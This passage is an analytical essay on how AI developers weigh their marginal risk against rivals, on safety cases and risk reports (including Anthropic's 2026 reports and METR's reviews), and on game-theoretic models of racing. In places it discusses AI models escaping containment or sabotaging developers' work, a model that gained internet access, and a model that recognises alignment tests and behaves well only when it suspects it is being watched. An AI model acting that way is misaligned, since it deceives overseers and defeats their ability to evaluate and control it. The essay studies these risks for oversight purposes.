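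An example with invented figures shows why these two conditions matter. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Thirty of them know about the rival's unprotected model and can run it, while the other 70 would try only one well-known product, which has strong safeguards. If its developer drops those safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 30 to 100. But if the developer assumes that all 100 will find the rival's model, it will conclude that dropping the safeguards adds no risk.

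These two conditions may become easier to meet over time. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so mainly people with resources can misuse them. But a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for less skilled people to download. A company's safeguards might therefore prevent many attacks in the month after a rival's release and far fewer a year later.

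The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Jones and colleagues found in *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that combining models produced harmful results much more often than using either model alone. A company that compares its model with one rival's at a time would overlook this danger. It might correctly find that its model is no more useful to attackers than the rival's, but releasing it could still help them do something they couldn't do before.

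The safeguard is redundant only if all three conditions hold, so moderate confidence in each one isn't enough. A company that was 80% sure of each, and thought they were independent, should be only about 51% sure of all three. Williams and colleagues show that a company has to establish much more than the existence of a careless rival. But they base their ratings mostly on argument rather than measurement, so they do not show that weakening a safeguard usually raises the risk.

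If a company could establish all three, its case would be strong. Williams and colleagues mention that scientists sometimes reason similarly about viruses. When several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk compared with a laboratory starting work on an entirely new pathogen. Those laboratories, however, are strictly regulated.

### Harms that grow with use

Accidents, unlike misuse, add up across companies. Williams and colleagues give the examples of models that worsen users' mental health, help with suicide attempts or offer bad medical advice.

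The main complication is that a new model may attract users who would otherwise have used a less safe one. Suppose a company's chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, and a rival's harms three in a million. The company gains 100 million users, 40 million of them from the rival. Its chatbot harms 100 people a year, but the rival's harms 120 fewer, so the release prevents 20 serious harms a year.

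If the company then lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its chatbot will harm 300 people. The release will now add 180 victims instead of preventing 20, even though the chatbot is no more dangerous than the rival's. For accidents, a careful developer can sometimes show that its release reduces the total harm, but it can hardly use a rival's carelessness to show that weaker safeguards are harmless.

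Williams and colleagues say that structural risks, which come from the way AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with each risky deployment. For example, if one employer uses a biased hiring tool and another employer starts using a different company's biased tool, the second tool can add to the number of applicants who are unfairly rejected.

An additional system could increase the risk of loss of control by more than the risk it poses alone. Williams and colleagues suggest that if several dangerous models escaped, they might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, making them even harder to control. This is speculative, and if the models shared the same underlying flaw, one more might instead add very little risk. Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control from the risks particular to open models because they see no substantial evidence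 that publishing a model's weights increases this risk compared with keeping them private. But they are comparing ways of releasing a model, not the effect of having more dangerous models.

A developer's own containment still matters when a rival's safeguards are weak. A terrorist can go to a different company for help, but a model that tries to escape must get past the containment of the developer running it.

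### A baseline that rises with each release

Even a company that measured its added risk perfectly would have to decide what to compare its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent in saying which baseline they used.

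An example with invented figures shows how much a post-AI baseline can hide. Suppose the chance of a major attack was 0.1% a year with the tools of 2023, and each new release adds another 0.1 points. A company's rule is to approve any release that adds no more than 0.2 points:

| Latest release | Chance of a major attack each year | Added since the previous release | Added since 2023 | Compared with 2023 |
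|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| 1st | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 2 times as high |
| 3rd | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 4 times |
| 10th | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | 11 times |
| 20th | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | 21 times |

All 20 releases pass if the company compares each with the one before. If it compares them with 2023 instead, the third release fails.

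A rule that compares each release with the previous one also rewards developers for taking smaller steps. A single release that added 0.6 points would fail the test, but six releases that added 0.1 points each would all pass, and the total risk would rise by the same amount. Smaller steps are an advantage if people learn enough from each one to stop in time, but the rule doesn't require them to stop, so it can't ensure that benefit by itself.

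The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls the build-up of such small increases "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). It also notes that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model. This admission carries some weight because some of the forum's members compare themselves with competitors in their own policies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, for instance, lets the company justify deployment with such comparisons, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered its score for this.

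People use the term "marginal risk" for quantities of very different sizes, so it can hide the choice of baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of various attacks if AI gives attackers no significant help, and then if all of them make full use of it. It calls the difference marginal risk, but this is the risk added by AI as a whole, not by one company's latest model. In the table, marginal risk after 20 releases would be 2 points on that definition, and 0.1 points for a company that compared its model with the previous one.

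Measured against a world without AI, the marginal risk of loss of control equals the absolute risk, because without AI there would be no AI system to lose control of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no comparable baseline. A developer can describe its marginal risk of loss of control as small compared with its absolute risk only if it is comparing its model with other AI systems.

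### Reasons to let the baseline move

The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons not to judge every model by the standards of a fixed year. A company that did so could fall behind if competitors used weaker safeguards, and it might not be able to continue for long without binding industry-wide standards. The world's dangers also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

The argument about falling behind is about competition, and doesn't show that a moving baseline measures risk any better. The argument about a changing world is stronger. Suppose that by 2026 most hospitals have much better defences than they did in 2023, partly because their own staff use AI to find security flaws. A new model that could have crippled a 2023 hospital might do little damage to a 2026 one. Measuring its risk against a 2023 baseline would then exaggerate the danger. That baseline could also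 understate the danger if hospitals had come to depend on AI systems that attackers could disrupt.

Finding out what a particular release will change therefore means comparing the present with and without it. Kagan's shopper would learn nothing useful from the number of chickens people ate in 1950. But the effect of one release can't show whether the total risk has become too high, just as the effect of one purchase can't show how many chickens are suffering. A fixed baseline is much better for that, provided researchers track changes in society's defences as well as in AI.

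The comparison with the present also depends on which rival models will still be available. An open model is a fairly permanent part of the baseline, but if people can reach a model only through a company's website, the company can withdraw it or fix its safeguards the next day. If a developer permanently published a dangerous model because a rival's website temporarily lacked safeguards, the release might add nothing to the risk that week but a great deal for years afterwards.

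Some proposals judge a model both against other current models and against a fixed limit. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest testing and monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter measures for open models well below them. As the best closed models improve, an open model with a given set of skills could move from the strict group to the light one without becoming any safer. The framework partly guards against this. Developers must suspend a release that crosses certain red lines, whatever other companies have released, and Tse and colleagues also ask them to review periodically whether growing capabilities should change their limits.

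*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing models with "appropriate base cases" to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. It also recommends including a margin of safety in thresholds because risk estimates are uncertain. A margin protects against mistakes about a single model, but not against a rising baseline. In the table, a company that halved its limit to 0.1 points would still approve all 20 releases.

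The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to know what that standard is. Like OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival, this could let the least careful developer set the standard. Even if everyone kept the promise, the total risk could grow, because safeguards that stay equally strict may leave more risk as models become more capable.

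Alaga and Chen instead ask developers to say which baseline they use and to be more open about the factors that affect risk. A company that had done the underlying work could publish both comparisons with little extra effort, and outsiders could then see a growing total that the comparison with rivals does not show. Alaga and Chen also want developers to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Developers of closed models could do this by restoring safeguards or withdrawing access, but developers of open models would have to act before release.

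## Can developers know how much risk they impose?

A developer that states its baseline still has to estimate its model's risk, and most of the ethical views depend on that estimate. A company that claims to make the world safer has to estimate the total risk with and without its models. Even someone who thinks that imposing a grave risk wrongs people, whatever other companies do, needs to know whether a particular model's risk is grave.

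Developers justify their decisions in two main kinds of document. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report states how much risk a developer's systems pose, whether high or low.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Safety cases come from older industries. A fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Britain then began to require a safety case for every offshore platform. In a safety case, the operator makes a general claim, such as "the crew could survive a gas fire", divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The operator can't run the platform until the regulator accepts the case.

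An AI developer might have to argue that its model won't sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's policy lists several kinds of evidence for this. Tests might show that the model can't sabotage work without people noticing, or that it has no tendency to deceive. The developer might also show that monitoring and restricted access would prevent sabotage. Anthropic expects that a simple argument from the model's limited abilities may be enough at first. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and the developer then has to rely on the model's motives and the company's controls, which are harder to assess.

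Safety cases and risk reports place the burden of proof differently. A safety case fails if the argument is unconvincing, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous. But a developer that honestly reports a high risk, or admits that it doesn't know the risk, has still done what a risk report requires. Karnofsky draws the same contrast in his defence of Anthropic's policy, where he says that a safety case exists to show that a company has met a standard, while a risk report describes the current level of risk.

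Anthropic's policy uses both. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety once its models reach certain capabilities, an approach Karnofsky compares to drug regulation. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't. It firmly commits to publishing Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

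In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. It said it would review a model before staff could use it and again before release, so the reviews cover internal use, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI decides for itself whether its safety cases are good enough, whereas an oil company has to convince a regulator.

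### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second, a 186-page document, on 14 August. The reports assess four threats: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of AI research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

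Anthropic also revised its February verdict on known weapons, because it had found that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for some contractors for eleven months, rather than because of any new capabilities. Those contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models in that time, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, so the gap may have added little risk. But Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it assessed that risk in February, and a safety case that relied on the filters would have contained the same mistake.

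The disclosure also gives some support to Karnofsky's hope that companies will be more honest in risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been sceptical of the reports but that Anthropic had revealed a good deal it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

Anthropic devotes much less space to whether the benefits justify the risks. In the February report, it spends about four pages on the benefits of "operating as a frontier AI company", which include especially beneficial uses of AI, showing that safety practices are workable, and informing the world about AI. It then assesses the overall risk and judges whether the benefits justify it in less than a page.

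A short judgement could still be right, but the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier don't by themselves justify releasing a particular model.

### Whether AI research had doubled its pace

The hardest rating to defend was the one for automated research. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

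METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion about this threat. Anthropic's models scored so highly on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to do all of it.

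In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but added that it might plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

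METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

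The gap between 1.97 and 2 makes no practical difference to anyone's safety. But people who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was below its threshold, while readers of the private one would have known it might be above.

METR's estimate shows how uncertain such measurements are. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval left out uncertainty about the method. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

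Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They subjectively attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The polls measured how productive employees felt, which can increase by much more than the pace of model improvement.

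On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. The same was true in August, but Anthropic's public statement then was about whether the doubling had already happened.

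Once a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers it if the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically require a pause.

### Why a good test result may not be reassuring

Even well-designed testing can rule out only fairly common failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With a million similar uses a day, there could still be up to 300 failures a day. To rule out a one-in-a-million failure with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

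This also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend.

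A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.04% of them, and there is a 67% chance that 1,000 tests will reveal no misbehavior. If it is suspicious in 5% of real uses, it will misbehave in 0.95% of them, or about 24 times as often as in the tests.

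The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. It might also be suspicious in most real conversations, in which case the tests would be fairly representative. The finding mainly makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and a safety case based on the model's motives relies on that evidence.

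One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real work. Researchers could also compare how a model behaves when it voices suspicion that it is being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't, though a model may not write down everything that affects its choices. A developer doesn't need to rely on the model's motives if it can show that its controls would stop a model that was trying to cause harm.

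Anthropic also warns in its policy that as AI systems take over research, they may produce much of the evidence people use to judge whether those systems are safe. If the systems were good at deception, developers would have to consider whether that evidence was unreliable.

### Turning evidence into a probability

Some researchers try to calculate the risk by estimating its parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides attacks into steps and estimates how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Experts judged what a model's benchmark scores implied for each quantity, and repeated random simulations combined their answers.

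A simple version multiplies the number of attempts each year by the chance that one succeeds and by the average damage. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts, a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage, the expected loss is

1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million.

If a new model increases the number of attempts by half and doubles the success rate, the expected loss rises to $300 million.

Suppose each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three are too low by that much, the true loss is 27 times the estimate, and if all three are too high, it is one twenty-seventh. Errors usually cancel out to some extent. If they are independent, and the factor of three marks a 90% range for each estimate on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the loss is a factor of about 6.7 either way. But the errors may not be independent, because experts who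 talk to one another and read the same papers may well make the same mistakes.

The simulations can show how uncertainty in the experts' answers affects the total, but not whether the experts were right about what a benchmark score means for a real attack. For ordinary cybercrime, researchers can check some of the estimates against past attacks. There is no such record for AI takeover, so a calculated probability of takeover is mostly expert opinion.

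The calculation is still useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it. A critic who thinks the success rate should be 10% can use that figure instead and see how the result changes, which isn't possible if a company only describes the risk as "low".

### Karnofsky's grey zone

A developer may no longer be able to make a good case that the risk is low, yet still lack the evidence to make a widely convincing case that it is high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". He thinks it may be vast, and that companies may remain in it for a long time.

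His example is Anthropic, which in May 2025 activated stronger protections against help with biological weapons because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a lot of work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

In 2023, Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety policies. METR suggested that a careful developer facing reckless rivals might sometimes continue its work, but should say openly that the work was no longer safe. The suggestion assumed, as Karnofsky did then, that people would recognise the moment when AI became dangerous. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to stop in time, but late enough for their warnings to persuade governments.

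The burden of proof matters most in the grey zone. Suppose that people would tolerate a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe, a limit chosen only for illustration, and that the evidence narrows the risk to a range:

| Range the evidence supports | If the developer must show safety | If others must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.05% | Deploy | Deploy |
| 0.01% to 5% | Do not deploy | Deploy |
| 1% to 10% | Do not deploy | Do not deploy |

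In the middle row, the decision depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. Failing to show that a risk is high does not show that it is low. If the true figure were equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%, the expected risk would be about 2.5%, or 25 times the limit.

### Waiting for proof, or going ahead and reporting

One response to the grey zone is not to deploy a model until its developer has shown that it is safe. Häggström takes this position, which fits the view that people have a claim against anyone who puts them in danger. The developer chose to create the risk and will profit from it, so it seems fair for the developer to bear the burden of not knowing how large it is.

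Requiring companies to show that their models are safe also gives them a reason to find out how much risk they impose, because a company that tests carelessly can't release its model. When others have to show danger instead, careless testing keeps the range of risk estimates wide, and the company may carry on.

The other response is to go ahead while reporting the risk openly, as Anthropic does under its current policy. Karnofsky complained that under the old policy, the threat of a pause put pressure on staff to find models safe. The same complaint would apply to any demand for proof that a company can't meet. He also expects that outsiders will compare companies' reports and press the weaker ones to improve.

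That pressure is a weak reason to abandon the demand for proof, since a company that can't meet an important safety standard may have a product it shouldn't release yet. If the standard is unreasonable, changing it openly would be better than dropping the requirement to meet one.

Reporting also has to give people enough information in time to act on it. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's review of the section on automated research came out almost four months after that date, when Anthropic was already using more capable models internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so the public learned METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning.

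Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for withholding some methods from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a government that could keep them confidential. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

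The choice between the responses is easier when a developer can deploy in stages. A safety case covers a particular use, so a company might be able to show that a model is safe for 50 vetted hospitals long before it could show the same for everyone. The company could learn from the hospitals' experience before widening access. Staged deployment doesn't help much with a model that might escape or sabotage its developer's work, because that danger begins with the first internal use.

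### When the assessor profits from the answer

In METR's calculations, methods that fitted the data about equally well gave results on both sides of Anthropic's threshold. A company assessing its own model therefore has a lot of room to favour itself without being dishonest.

The August report is fairly weak evidence of such a bias. Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than its private analysis, as one would expect from a company protecting its interests. But the central estimate really was below two, and METR agreed about the overall risk.

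A company's preferred answer isn't always obvious. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it announced that it had met the threshold. Rapid progress might alarm regulators, but it could also attract investors. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks in a securities filing, so securities law may explain the announcement as much as candour does.

Demanding a safety case doesn't remove the bias. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An AI company whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe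 could easily make the same assumption.

Outside reviewers help if they are free to disagree. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Karnofsky admits that suitable reviewers may be hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees share social circles with safety researchers and could become major donors to the organisations that might review the company. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

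The terms of a review affect how much it proves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can suppress bad reviews, the public should give less weight to the good ones that appear. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact evidence, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

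METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports twice, which suggests that its need for access hasn't stopped it from speaking out. Its reviews still give it no direct power over a release, which Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. According to Brinsa, the officer is now McCandlish, who also defended the redactions.

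## Would restraint by one developer change anything?

A company that can't show its model is safe may still doubt that holding it back would help anyone. If rivals carried on, the public could face almost the same danger, and the careful company would lose money and influence. But if rivals slowed down too, or governments stepped in, one company's restraint could do a lot of good. People who disagree about this mostly disagree about what rivals want and how they would respond.

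### Three pictures of the race

Game theorists describe such choices with payoff tables. In the tables below, a careful developer and a rival each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is the careful developer's result, and the second is the rival's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

The most familiar picture is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
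|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A developer that holds back alone ends up worse off. An enforceable agreement would help both companies, but each would be tempted to cheat.

In a stag hunt, each company prefers restraint if the other joins in:

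| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who each chase a hare instead if they don't trust the others to stay. A developer in this position races only because it fears being left behind. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 1 + 3p from holding back and 2 + p from racing, so it should hold back when p is more than one half. If one developer visibly pauses, the other might become confident enough to do the same.

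The last picture has a rival slightly behind the leader that would welcome the leader's pause:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Developer races | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

This rival prefers to race whether or not the other developer holds back. It also prefers a race to a joint pause, because a pause would leave it in second place, so it has no reason to sign even an enforceable agreement. Somebody would have to compel it or pay it to stop.

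Karnofsky sees some of Anthropic's competitors this way, though he declines to name them and accepts that the situation could change. He says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk model if an industry-wide pause looked possible, and he can imagine circumstances in which it should stop alone. He objects to promising this in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well.

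He wrote that in February 2026. In November, OpenAI proposed common limits that would apply to its own models. A company that only wanted to overtake Anthropic would have had less reason to do this. But a company gives up little by proposing a limit, and OpenAI's proposal isn't evidence of what other companies want.

Some people think that if a leading developer halted, the payoffs would change. The commenter who compared AI companies to people planning to murder Bob argued that hardly any company has ever closed a multibillion-dollar business for ethical reasons, let alone for fear of causing human extinction. He expected such a decision to frighten the public, the staff of rival companies, and their friends. His opponent doubted that other companies would change course. GovAI thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. It expected much less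 reaction to a report in which a company admits the risk is unacceptable and deploys its model anyway.

A halt could be worth trying even if it would probably fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the race continues, 21% if one company stops and nobody follows, and 10% if its halt leads governments to restrain everyone. Stopping then lowers the expected risk if the chance of persuading governments is above about 9%. If a failed halt would instead raise the risk to 25%, the chance would have to be above about 33%. A failed halt could also make the next warning less credible, because people might see it as crying wolf, as Karnofsky fears.

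### A mathematical model of the race

The payoff tables take each company's preferences as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead works out how much safety competing teams would choose to give up.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

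Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

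s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n),

or s = 1 if that figure is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Their formulas give these results when e is 1:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
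| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Teams have less reason to take risks when skill matters much more than haste (a high μ). Less enmity between teams (a lower e) also reduces the danger. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities and a μ of 2, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

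More surprisingly, knowledge of teams' capabilities can increase the risk. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind will give up safety to stay ahead. In every row of the table, the risk is highest when everyone knows every team's capability, although Armstrong and colleagues found that this can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

Extra teams can also lower the risk. When μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger contest is less likely to be weak.

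The teams in the model choose their safety levels without seeing each other's choices. Letting one team commit to a safety level first shows what unilateral restraint might achieve. If there are two teams, μ and e both equal 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose one team credibly commits to complete safety before the other chooses. The second team then wins with probability 1 − s²/2, and its best choice of s is about 0.82. At that level it wins two-thirds of the time, but the risk of disaster falls to about 12%. The team that committed also gains, because its chance of winning safely rises from 25% to 33%.

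This result counts against Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer holds back, the least careful ones set the pace. The less careful team wins more often, but it takes more precautions because it can win without skipping as many.

The result reverses if the rival ignores the danger. Against a team that always chooses a safety level of zero (s = 0), a team committed to complete safety can never win, so disaster is certain. Choosing a safety level of one third instead would give a 7% chance of avoiding disaster. Karnofsky's case against a unilateral pause is therefore much stronger when rivals dismiss the danger than when they fear both the danger and losing.

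The model is very simple. It treats safety as a single number, assumes that only the first system matters, and leaves out governments, which could respond to one team's restraint by restraining the others.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

A dangerous release can happen even if no developer is greedy or hostile. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Each member estimates the benefit with some error. A harmful step will still be taken if just one member is too optimistic about it. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

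The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and a huge explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

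Suppose that five AI developers could each publish the weights of a model with the same dangerous skill, and that publication would have a true value to the world of −1. Each developer estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Their estimates might be −2.1, −1.3, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. The average, −0.94, is close to the true value, and four of the five developers would keep their models private, but the fifth would publish its weights, which nobody could then recall.

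Each developer has about a 15.9% chance of wrongly estimating that the value is positive. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should act only if their estimate is well above zero. In one version of their model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. A threshold of 1 would change the example as follows:

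| Who requires an estimate above 1 | Chance that somebody publishes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
| One developer | 51% |
| All five | 11% |

The risk falls by 7 percentage points if one developer is cautious and by 47 if all five are. The higher threshold would also prevent some good releases.

The example fits open models best, because one publication is enough to make the skill available to everyone. It fits less well when each company's release adds its own harm. Real developers are also unlikely to make independent errors. If they all read the same research, they are more likely to be right or wrong together, which weakens the curse. But the model leaves out the money they can make from a release, which may push all their estimates upwards.

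Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would make people in such situations less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle. People who act alone are sometimes right when everyone else is wrong. This objection is stronger when somebody can reverse a mistake than when a developer has permanently published a dangerous model.

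Another remedy is for developers to share their evidence before anyone acts, though the race model suggests that they should choose carefully what to share. Evidence of a danger could correct an optimist's mistake, but news that a rival has almost caught up could lead the leading developer to take less care over safety.

### What rivals did when companies held back

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. This is the clearest case of rivals following Anthropic's example. In an essay that Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes one way good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the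 practice after a few recruits do this.

Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits may name a practice mainly to fit in. He also points out that, as Amodei admits, a company in second place can set this kind of example, which weakens one reason for staying at the frontier. Copying a framework also requires a much smaller sacrifice than copying a pause.

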